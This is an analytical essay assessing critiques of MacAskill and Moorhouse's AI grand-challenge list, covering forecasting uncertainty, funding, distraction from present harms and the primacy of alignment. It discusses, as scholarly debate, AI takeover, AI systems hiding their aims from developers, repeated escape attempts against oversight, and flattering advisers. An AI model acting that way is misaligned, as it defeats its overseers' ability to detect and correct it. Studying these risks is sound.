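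Nordmann defended his position in *Mind the gap revisited*, written with Arie Rip, a scholar of science policy (Nordmann and Rip, 2009). Some people had argued that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that studying imaginary devices takes time away from studying real ones. Ethicists were fascinated by machines that could read thoughts, for example, but paid little attention to deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also change a patient's mood and even personality. Nordmann and Rip wanted scientists and ethicists to discuss the quality of promises and to hold people to account for the claims they made.

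### Whether MacAskill and Moorhouse make the slide

The wording of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does slip in the way Nordmann describes. It begins with a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, but a few paragraphs later it states unconditionally that the world "will need to handle these challenges fast".

But MacAskill and Moorhouse spend a large part of their paper arguing for their "if", which the people Nordmann criticised had mostly not done. They say that a century of progress in under a decade is "in fact likely", and they give figures that others can dispute. Moorhouse told an online critic that their claims are conditional on an intelligence explosion, and agreed that most of them matter less without one. So they do not make the slide in their main argument, whatever one thinks of their growth calculation.

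Some entries are more vulnerable because they depend on a second uncertain condition. A molecular printer would require both an intelligence explosion and chemistry that works as Drexler hoped. Someone who gives the explosion a 60 percent chance could consistently give the printer a much lower one. This is easy to forget when the printer appears in the same list as problems that require only capable AI.

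### Asteroids and nuclear wars

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they distrust the probabilities. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and the 2 percent reflected only how imprecisely they had measured its path. Further measurements settled the question. A 10 percent estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade is different because the uncertainty comes mostly from events that have not happened yet, and more research is unlikely to remove it.

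Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero and further research could settle the matter. The risk of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth was speculative, but the risk of nuclear war is not. They think catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss, because it depends on assumptions about future systems that may be false. In a famous example, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a robot told to buy paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal, and that its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

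Sceptics also say that estimates of AI risk have no proper foundation. An insurer can base a probability on millions of past car journeys, and a poker player can calculate one from the rules and the cards. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a comparable set of past cases nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude.

This criticism applies to only part of the lists. Narayanan and Kapoor call misalignment "speculative", and it corresponds to AI takeover, one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten headings. Narayanan and Kapoor include concentration of power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian governments among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

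AI Futures first answers that the distinction is incoherent. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters also differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone who knew the whole future would give either event a probability of 0 or 100 percent, and facts that are now unknown, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan soon, could settle either question. AI Futures concedes that AI is the harder case but says the difference is only one of degree.

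The reply is convincing about the numbers but less so about the distinction itself. Nuclear weapons exist and two of them have destroyed cities, so nobody wonders whether the risk from them might be zero. People can reasonably wonder that about an AI takeover or a printer for molecules.

AI Futures also replies that even if the distinction makes sense, ignoring speculative risks is a dangerous habit. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about COVID-19. "Growthers" saw a virus spreading fast in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" expected the world to stay much as it was, and thought the worst forecasts relied on too many unproven assumptions. The growthers were right. AI Futures says the mistake is to treat great uncertainty about a danger as certainty that one is safe.

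COVID-19 is only one example, and AI Futures itself mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, when nothing happened. Judging whether the growthers' method is reliable would require a record of all such alarms, including the forgotten ones. Anybody could also watch the number of COVID-19 cases doubling, while most of the lists have no comparable measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond to speculative risks by funding research that would reduce the uncertainty, and by preferring policies that help whichever view of AI is right. Their asteroid example supports this approach, since astronomers responded to a speculative risk by measuring it. Timing is the more serious difficulty, because astronomers had nearly eight years between the warning and the possible impact, while researchers may not be able to tell whether a very capable AI system would deceive its makers until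 somebody has built one.

### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar tries to say how far ahead it is reasonable to look. His *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defends anticipatory ethics, which means working out the ethical problems of a technology before it is in wide use. He thinks it is most worthwhile under four conditions:

- The technology is progressing rapidly.
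- Little time may pass between a discovery and its use throughout society.
- The best and worst possible outcomes are far apart.
- People can still influence which outcome they get.

Lazar thinks AI clearly meets the conditions on progress and on the range of outcomes. He calls the condition on time contentious because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion is slow. He replies that AI companies already control the software that billions of people use, so they can deliver a new model as an update. Google's founders needed about five years to bring the research behind its search engine to hundreds of millions of people, but by 2010 a new method for predicting clicks could go from an academic conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. On influence, he contrasts AI with human cloning. Ethicists can do little about cloning except advise for or against it, while the designers of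 an AI agent can build safeguards into it.

Lazar's technological horizon is the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from present AI and institutions. Within it, he asks what hazards a plausible extension of today's AI would create if companies released it into today's society, without trying to predict how everything will turn out. For example, a few large platform companies dominate the digital economy, so agents that act on people's behalf would tend to concentrate power further. That claim could be right even if other forces prevented the concentration.

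This careful method makes the claims harder to test. Lazar says that machine learning has caused less discrimination than readers of the research might have feared, because researchers warned early and developers responded. But discrimination would also have been lower than feared if the fears had been exaggerated. One way to tell which explanation is right would be to compare organisations that followed the researchers' advice with similar ones that did not.

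Near the end of his essay, Lazar says he suspects that transformative AI lies within the horizon. He sees a real prospect of it within a decade, probably built by today's leading companies on designs similar to today's, and released into a society much like the present one. Researchers could therefore prepare something like standard operating procedures now and adapt them when the time comes. For most of the essay, though, he seems likely to put transformative AI beyond the horizon. He says that predicting what it could do for science would be like predicting the result of infinite wishes from a genie, and that looking past the horizon is probably a bad strategy in general.

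He reduces the dispute to whether transformative AI will resemble current systems and whether the rest of the world will look much as it does today when that AI arrives. These two questions also help divide MacAskill and Moorhouse's list. A coup with obedient machines or a dispute over an AI agent's debts could arise at the start of an explosion, when both answers might still be yes. Molecular factories and probes would come after decades' worth of further progress, when the world would look different. So if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the speed of change, the later items on their list become harder to think about in advance.

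### Long chains and separate routes

Even without reliable probabilities, one can compare claims by how many uncertain steps each requires. Take a mass attack with insect-sized drones. Suppose that engineers have a 70 percent chance of building a useful drone. Suppose also that, if each earlier step happens, there is a 50 percent chance that factories can make millions cheaply, a 50 percent chance that the drones can find their targets, a 40 percent chance that somebody orders an attack, and a 50 percent chance that defences fail. Multiplying these gives 3.5 percent, although no single step looked very unlikely. The numbers are invented, but any story that depends on five uncertain steps is much less likely than its individual steps suggest.

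Separate routes to the same harm raise its probability. Suppose that capable AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving, and that it would give an aspiring dictator three ways to take power: replacing soldiers with machines, using surveillance to find every opponent, or controlling software that the government cannot do without. If each has a 10 percent chance of succeeding and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 percent. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that capable AI arrives gives about 22 percent. The routes would probably not be independent, since a country with strong courts might block all three, and this dependence would lower the total.

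MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument has seven steps. If each step has a 90 percent chance of being right, given the steps before it, the whole argument has a 48 percent chance of being right. At 80 percent each, the chance is 21 percent. But critics can misuse this method by splitting one step into several and lowering the overall probability for each one. They can also forget that a step is often more likely to be right if the previous one is. And some entries on the list do not need all seven steps.

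Estimates of AI risk also differ so much partly because small disagreements about each step in a chain can add up to a large disagreement about the conclusion. For example, raising each of the five drone probabilities by ten percentage points increases the result from 3.5 to 8.6 percent.

### What people can check

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on several trends that will either continue or stop.

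| Trend as of early 2025 | Yearly rate | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 4.5 times as much | Much slower growth before about 2031 |
| Computing power needed to train a model of a given ability | A third as much | Models that improve only when training runs get bigger |
| Gains from techniques applied after training | Like 3 times as much computing power | Better tools and prompts that no longer help existing models |
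| Cost of running a model of a given ability | A tenth as much | Level prices for the same test scores |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5 times as much | Companies that stop adding hardware |

The date of 2031 follows from MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before electric power and other limits stop them. At 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years. The figure for gains after training is the weakest of the five because it comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic. Researchers have already tested one related assumption, and METR's time horizons have grown faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse supposed.

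They also predict that mathematics and computer science will speed up much more than particle physics or drug development. The results of 2026 fit this so far. But all these checks concern the early steps of the argument. The trends could all continue while slow experiments kept technology as a whole from speeding up much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose a trigger for action, the point when AI has automated half the labour in machine-learning research. Commitments tied to a trigger avoid Nordmann's slide, because nobody has to act on the "then" until the "if" has come true. They can still fail through bad timing, and Moorhouse accepts that a simple trigger could come too late if an AI system were hiding its aims.

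The trigger would also need a better definition. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to try. If AI takes over all the coding, it has automated half of the old labour, but the same team can work at most twice as fast. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, spans that limit. Observers could therefore disagree about whether a company had already passed the trigger, depending on whether they counted hours, tasks or results.

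Two of the critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, have made testable predictions of their own. They say that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that chance plays such a large part in these events that the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can know. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

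AI Futures doubts that the limit on forecasting ability happens to lie at the human level. It notes that in 1980, people might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Later research identified superforecasters who did better, and then better ways of combining many people's forecasts. It concedes that forecasting is one of the more plausible areas for a limit at that level.

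Researchers can test the prediction by having people and AI systems answer the same questions on the same day. They often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language models on ForecastBench, its continuing comparison of the two. The models were catching up, and a simple projection suggested they would draw level around the end of 2026.

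If AI only matched human forecasters, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny only that AI will get meaningfully ahead. ForecastBench is also an imperfect test of their claim, because it includes many questions about economic data as well as politics. And they are unsure how to treat an AI that wins only by correcting well-known human faults such as overconfidence. But a clear and lasting AI lead over the best human teams in forecasting elections and wars would be a serious problem for them. They expect people to keep control of AI partly because they think AI will never be much more capable than people who use it.

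## The objection that the lists divert attention from present harms

Even a sound forecast can do harm if it takes up time that people needed for something else. Researchers who study biased software or deepfake pornography have long made this objection to predictions of AI catastrophe. The objection grew much louder in 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and leading scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

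Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that the risks worth worrying about were "here now, not in a science fiction future". A month later, the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in reply.

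Critics who talk of distraction may mean that frightening stories make people forget present harms, draw money and talent away from work on those harms, distract lawmakers from them, or help AI companies. These claims need different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

If people can only worry so much, those who have just read about extinction should care less about bias or lost jobs than those who have not. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited half Americans and half Britons.

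Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

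The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. Capability is on a five-point scale, and likelihood and impact are on ten-point scales.

| What participants rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
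| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Only the −0.42 result looks like evidence of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some would succeed by luck, and after the correction this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the larger June experiment. In the February experiment, the extinction headlines made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause immediate harm. In the June experiment, all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

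Wishful thinking by the researchers is unlikely to explain the results. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Hoes called the extinction stories "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so any bias she had probably favoured the opposite finding.

A more serious limit of the experiments is that a rating scale does not force anyone to choose. A participant can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has a fixed number of sitting days. Reading a few headlines once also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, and the experiments did not measure how foundations or legislatures behave. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense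 of present ones.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also interprets the results as evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted from present harms, while leaving open whether funding, expertise and regulation are diverted from them. It discusses the results alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

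Extinction stories may also not affect people very strongly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If it is right, campaigners who mainly fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms, the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

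### Where the money goes

AI safety, which focuses mainly on catastrophic risks, now has far more charitable money than work on present harms. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders. Its estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and its projections to about $1.85 billion for 2026, although some money may be counted twice because funders also give through one another.

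The 2026 total should be discounted somewhat. More than half of it is a billion dollars that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has set aside for catastrophic risks in general. Another $250 million of it is the amount Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its grants for making society resilient to AI. That programme also covers AI's effects on young people, which are a present harm.

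MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces the largest recent commitment to work closer to present harms. Ten American foundations promised the money over five years, or $100 million a year on average, for democracy, education, culture, labour and security. They count automated decisions about credit and lending under security. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes an early round, including $500,000 for TechEquity, which tries to hold the technology industry to account. In Europe, European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* announces a much smaller sum for groups that have fought biometric surveillance and social scoring.

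Other large grants are hard to classify. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave more than $75 million in 2025, but some of that paid for present benefits. Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports that the recipients included a group that uses AI to advise small farmers.

None of this shows diversion, since a funding gap between two fields may only mean that one has richer supporters. Evidence of diversion would be a fall in funding for work on present harms, or a donor who had planned to support that work and switched to AI safety. Funding for work on present harms seems to have grown. Donors had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to ethical AI by 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*, and the $500 million pledge came afterwards. The two fields also draw on largely different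 donors, so money that Coefficient withheld from AI safety would not obviously go to a civil rights group.

The money might well go to malaria nets, though, and here the critics have a stronger case. David Thorstad, whose arguments against explosive growth appeared earlier, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that effective altruists had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, or even billions, away from "saving lives for $5,000 a life right now". At that price, the $409 million that Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025 could have saved about 80,000 people. The true number would be lower because the cheapest ways of saving lives would run out first, but it would still be large.

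In 2024, Open Philanthropy still gave roughly twice as much to global health and wellbeing as to AI safety, which received about $136 million, according to calculations by Jacob Haimes, who hosts the podcast. When Coefficient invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it now donates the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. It expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

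Thorstad also thinks that people worried about extinction have taken over the phrase "AI safety", making it harder for researchers who study the militarisation of AI or the theft of data by foreign governments to get money. That complaint applies much better to a field devoted to AI takeover than to the lists of grand challenges, which include military AI. One of the funders in Manifund's bulletin, the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, concentrates on misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, which are close to the subjects on the lists. It planned to donate up to $100 million in 2026, but part of that was for animal welfare and other causes.

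The evidence on talent is much thinner. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a complaint by Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, that academics who publicly denounce the harms of technology often choose to study the latest fashionable invention, which few people use yet and which is not hurting anyone. This is an observation by someone who knows the field, and it concerns critics of technology as much as futurists. To test it, somebody would have to follow researchers' careers and find out what they would otherwise have worked on.

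### What lawmakers have done

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into premises and checked each one. For every supposed effect of talk of existential risk, they asked whether it happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it drew attention from present harms. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he has an interest in the answer.

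The best evidence against this objection comes from legislation and executive action. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of the alarm, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed the one bill that focused on catastrophic risk and the largest models. If fear of catastrophe had made politicians lose interest in present harms, he should have signed that bill and vetoed the others.

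International meetings at first fit the critics' account more closely. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for a meeting of governments, since climate summits also discuss global warming more than local air pollution. But policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords had also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers.

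These cases rule out a simple version of the claim, that lawmakers who hear about extinction stop passing other laws. They cannot show how many more laws on bias or surveillance would exist if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept there could be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning racist material out of training data might be a priority for someone worried about present AI but nearly useless to someone worried about a takeover.

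The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, makes a different argument, which this evidence does not refute. *The AGI Mythology* (2025) warns that the promise of AGI gives lawmakers "an excuse to sit on their hands", not that it leads them to write too many laws about the distant future. It says AGI becomes "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything takes priority over any harm it does along the way. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres on the grounds that people will not cooperate to stop climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it.

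This mechanism works mostly through hope and rivalry, so counting bills on deepfakes does not test it. A better test would be to examine decisions where officials gave the race to AGI as their reason for leaving companies alone, or for giving them electricity and land. The AI Now Institute thinks the US government has acted this way under both Biden and Trump. MacAskill and Moorhouse could contribute to the problem, since they too describe enormous wealth and a contest between nations, though they also list careless racing as a danger in its own right.

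### Who gains from talk of vast power

Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers but presents them as a threat instead of a promise. A critic who says a product will destroy everything still accepts the company's claim that it is powerful enough to change everything. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applies the idea to AI.

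In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar gives a good example from before the current AI boom. Shoshana Zuboff warned that companies would use targeted advertising to control people like puppets. She believed too much of what advertisers said about themselves, since research has found that such targeting has modest effects, if any. Lazar admits that work like his own runs the same risk, because anyone who prepares for powerful AI has to agree to some extent with the people selling it.

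Emily Bender and Alex Hanna object more strongly. They published "AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype" in 2023, and their 2025 book *The AI Con* treats people who promise paradise and people who predict doom as two sides of the same coin. *Nature*'s editors claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. They quoted Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute as saying that industry leaders' open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

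If these critics are right, investment should rise after prominent warnings, or internal documents should show companies spreading alarm on purpose. Swoboda and colleagues found neither. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute both the money and the alarm to ChatGPT. They add that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public invites regulation. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to the authorities, which a company that wanted to advertise danger would be unlikely to do.

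Attributing the investment to ChatGPT overlooks that people who expected the Singularity founded OpenAI. In 2015 they announced that human-level AI could bring unimaginable benefit, or unimaginable damage "if built or used incorrectly". Ideas about AI's vast future power therefore probably did increase investment, though over a decade and not through newspaper headlines. The AI Now Institute goes further and argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. This is hard to measure, and it has little bearing on present harms unless those people would otherwise have held the industry back.

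Some critics of AI dislike the argument from hype too. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, call it "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening. They write that officials have revoked people's visas because AI tools flagged something they had said. Critics who insist that AI is mostly advertising may miss such harm, because a government can use a tool against people even if the tool works poorly.

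### Lists that are mostly not about extinction

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns extinction, which makes up only part of the lists. Hoes and Gilardi showed people stories about AI as a catastrophe, but none about a court deciding who must pay for an AI agent's mistake. In their data, ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups. The risk that a ruler replaces his soldiers with machines does not clearly belong to either group, so the results do not show how stories about it would affect people's other worries.

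The lists might distract less than extinction stories, because several entries are larger versions of present harms. Software that helps a government find visa holders whose opinions it dislikes is an early form of what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a power-concentrating mechanism, and deepfakes are an early form of epistemic disruption. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that social and political harms from existing AI can also make other catastrophes more likely. Brauner and Chan's *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) made the related case that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. Where this is true, one law can serve both purposes. For example, a rule that makes police disclose their surveillance software protects people now and makes a later seizure of power harder to hide.

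But causes that need similar skills can also compete more for people's time than causes that need different ones. Few lawyers would give up a case about biased lending to work on rogue superintelligence, which needs other skills, but they are well suited to drafting rules on the property rights of AI systems. A list framed in legal terms could therefore take up more of their time than any prediction of catastrophe. No one seems to have studied whether this happens.

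The lists also answer an older criticism. Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson objected in 2023 that people who think only about the worst outcomes offer no guidance for the much likelier worlds in which humanity survives but society changes permanently. Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten headings are about such worlds. Adding topics does not answer a further complaint, which is that too few people choose the priorities. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes the charge that wealthy people in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and its examples of actual suffering include disinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate language models.

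Supporters of early work also point out that some present harms were once forecasts, including the algorithmic discrimination that Lazar thinks early warnings reduced. A rule to address only present harms would have delayed those warnings until people had been harmed. But Lazar also lists early warnings that turned out badly. Some people predicted that personalised news feeds would inevitably trap everyone in an echo chamber, and others predicted that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. Researchers on bias could run an existing system, count its errors and show developers how to reduce them. The people who predicted the end of democracy reasoned from what the technology could conceivably do, and left out how voters, parties and newspapers would respond.

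## The objection that alignment must come first

Some critics accept the growth forecasts but still reject the lists. They expect superintelligence within years and hold the all-or-nothing view that MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote against. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would make every other challenge irrelevant, and an aligned one could deal with those challenges better than anyone could today, so people should work on alignment now and leave the rest.

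MacAskill and Moorhouse set out this dilemma themselves in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Its weak point is that it leaves open whom the superintelligence is aligned with. A superintelligence perfectly aligned with a dictator would help him stay in power, and would solve other people's problems only if he wanted it to. The dilemma also leaves out the years before superintelligence, when people will already have very capable AI.

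### Colbourn and Moorhouse

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence, put the objection to Moorhouse in an online exchange in 2025. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover is about 90 percent if anyone builds superintelligence, and that most of the other 10 percent depends on exotic factors beyond human control. He also thinks that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed people can align superintelligence, and that nobody has shown this to be possible even in principle.

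Moorhouse agreed that failing at alignment would undermine almost everything else, but denied that alignment should therefore get all the effort. He compared it to car safety before a wedding. A crash on the way would ruin every other preparation, yet no couple spends the whole budget on preventing one. Colbourn objected that crashes are unlikely. He proposed instead a couple in which one partner is about to join a mission to Mars, and half the engineers on the guest list expect the mission to kill its crew. He argued that this couple should spend everything on stopping the launch.

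The two analogies differ mainly in the probability of disaster, and neither man had a strong argument for his own figure. Moorhouse, who thinks humanity will more likely than not avoid a takeover, recalled predictions from the 1970s that population growth would cause a general collapse by 2000. Sceptics were right to doubt those predictions, although they couldn't have described the advances in farming that would help prevent the collapse. The example shows that people can reasonably doubt a disaster without knowing how the world will avoid it, but it doesn't support a probability of 40 percent over one of 90 percent.

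Colbourn's side has the same problem. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will. That supports Colbourn's complaint about the missing proof but not the 90 percent figure, because engineers often succeed at things nobody had proved possible.

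Colbourn also said that superintelligence would need at least "13 9s" of safety, or a failure rate of one in ten trillion. Another commenter thought one or two nines might be enough, because an AI would get perhaps hundreds or thousands of real chances to escape, not trillions, and developers who caught it once could study the attempt and prevent the next.

Most of the difference comes from what happens after a failed attempt. If an AI makes 1,000 escape attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If the first failure always ends the attempts, the chance of an escape stays at 1 percent. So the commenter's lower standard is adequate only if developers notice a failed attempt, understand it and respond effectively.

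### How much a high risk changes priorities

Moorhouse compared someone who puts the chance of takeover at 1 percent with someone who puts it at 60 percent. Moorhouse assumed that takeover work matters in proportion to the chance of a takeover, and all other work in proportion to the chance of avoiding one. Takeover work is then 60 times as important for the more worried person as for the less worried one, and other work is about 0.4 times (40/99) as important.

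The table extends this to other probabilities. The last column compares the two kinds of work for the same person, assuming that the stakes are equal and that an extra dollar goes equally far in both.

| Chance of takeover | Takeover work, compared with someone at 1% | Other work, compared with someone at 1% | Takeover work divided by other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
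| 30% | 30 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.10 | 9 |

At Colbourn's 90 percent, takeover work is nine times as important as other work. Other work could still come first if it were so neglected that an extra dollar achieved more than nine times as much there. Suppose that doubling the money in a field always buys the same amount of progress. The progress from an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the money already in the field. Manifund put charitable funding for AI safety at about $570 million in 2025. If all of that went to preventing takeover, the next dollar would do more good on any equally tractable problem with less than about $63 million, a ninth of that amount.

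*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) makes this kind of case for neglected subjects such as the welfare of AI systems and AI's powers of persuasion. But neglect is an advantage only if somebody can make progress. If a dollar spent on space law today is one-twentieth as likely to change anything as a dollar spent on alignment, the threshold falls from $63 million to about $3 million.

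The two problems can also differ in their stakes. Suppose that a world without a takeover would on average achieve only 20 percent of its potential, because of dictators, wars or bad decisions about digital minds. Preventing a takeover would then preserve 20 points of value, while solving everything else would add 80. If a dollar removes the same fraction of either problem, alignment's ninefold advantage shrinks to 2.25. If the world would achieve 80 percent of its potential anyway, the advantage grows to 36. People who expect things to go well once AI is under control have much more reason to put alignment first.

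Colbourn can avoid this calculation because he thinks only a halt to superintelligence would prevent takeover. But on that view, most alignment research would help almost as little as work on space law, so he is arguing that a pause must come first, rather than alignment. A ban on superintelligence would also leave weaker AI in use, which may be enough to cause some of the problems on the list, such as a coup with obedient machines. Colbourn accepts that the rest of the list would matter once people could build superintelligence safely, or decided to take the remaining risk.

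### What cannot wait for superintelligence

The best reason not to leave everything to aligned superintelligence is that some problems arrive before it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a human seizure of power would probably become possible before an AI takeover, since an AI can take over more easily with the help of people who already have some power. The argument from timing is convincing for coups, some weapons, and AI that disrupts public debate before anyone has AI good enough to help govern it. It does not apply to interstellar probes, for which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement to delay launches. Such an agreement would itself leave the problem to superintelligence.

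MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about closing opportunities is weaker. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and the two expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. They note that the last important space treaty has lasted almost 60 years effectively unchanged. But for most of that time nobody could profitably mine an asteroid, so the treaty never had to stop a country from taking something it badly wanted. Rules that haven't been tested in that way may not survive an intelligence explosion.

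Political delays are a better reason to start some kinds of work now, because AI can do little to speed up a ratification vote or the next election. This supports choosing responsible leaders and teaching them about AI now more than it supports settling the details of digital rights, since the people in office could adopt better proposals later.

Bargains made before anyone knows who will win are appealing, but the example of the United States and China has two difficulties. A guaranteed 20 percent of the world economy is worth the same on average as a 20 percent chance of all of it, so a guaranteed share appeals only to governments that prefer certainty. The winner might also be strong enough to break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very challenging. Their domestic example is stronger because almost everyone in the United States might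 now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government, and the country already has courts and elections that new rules could protect.

Early work can also affect who gets advice from superintelligence and whether they listen. Officials may lack permission to use the best models, or may prefer an adviser who flatters them. This is a good answer to people who expect aligned AI to solve the remaining problems, because aligned AI can't help a government that never consults it. But wider access is also risky, because the same model might help someone design a biological weapon.

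Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, raised a deeper problem in a discussion with MacAskill. People have only their own judgement to assess progress on ethical and philosophical questions, and an AI may find it easier to produce answers that seem right than answers that are right. Even leaders who asked an aligned superintelligence what to do with the future might therefore follow bad advice.

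MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that shapes human preferences, such as a way for religious believers to make it much harder for their children to change their minds. They want a few people to build up expertise in case these affect other challenges. So the deferral argument removes some of the most speculative entries from their list, and they agree that these can wait.

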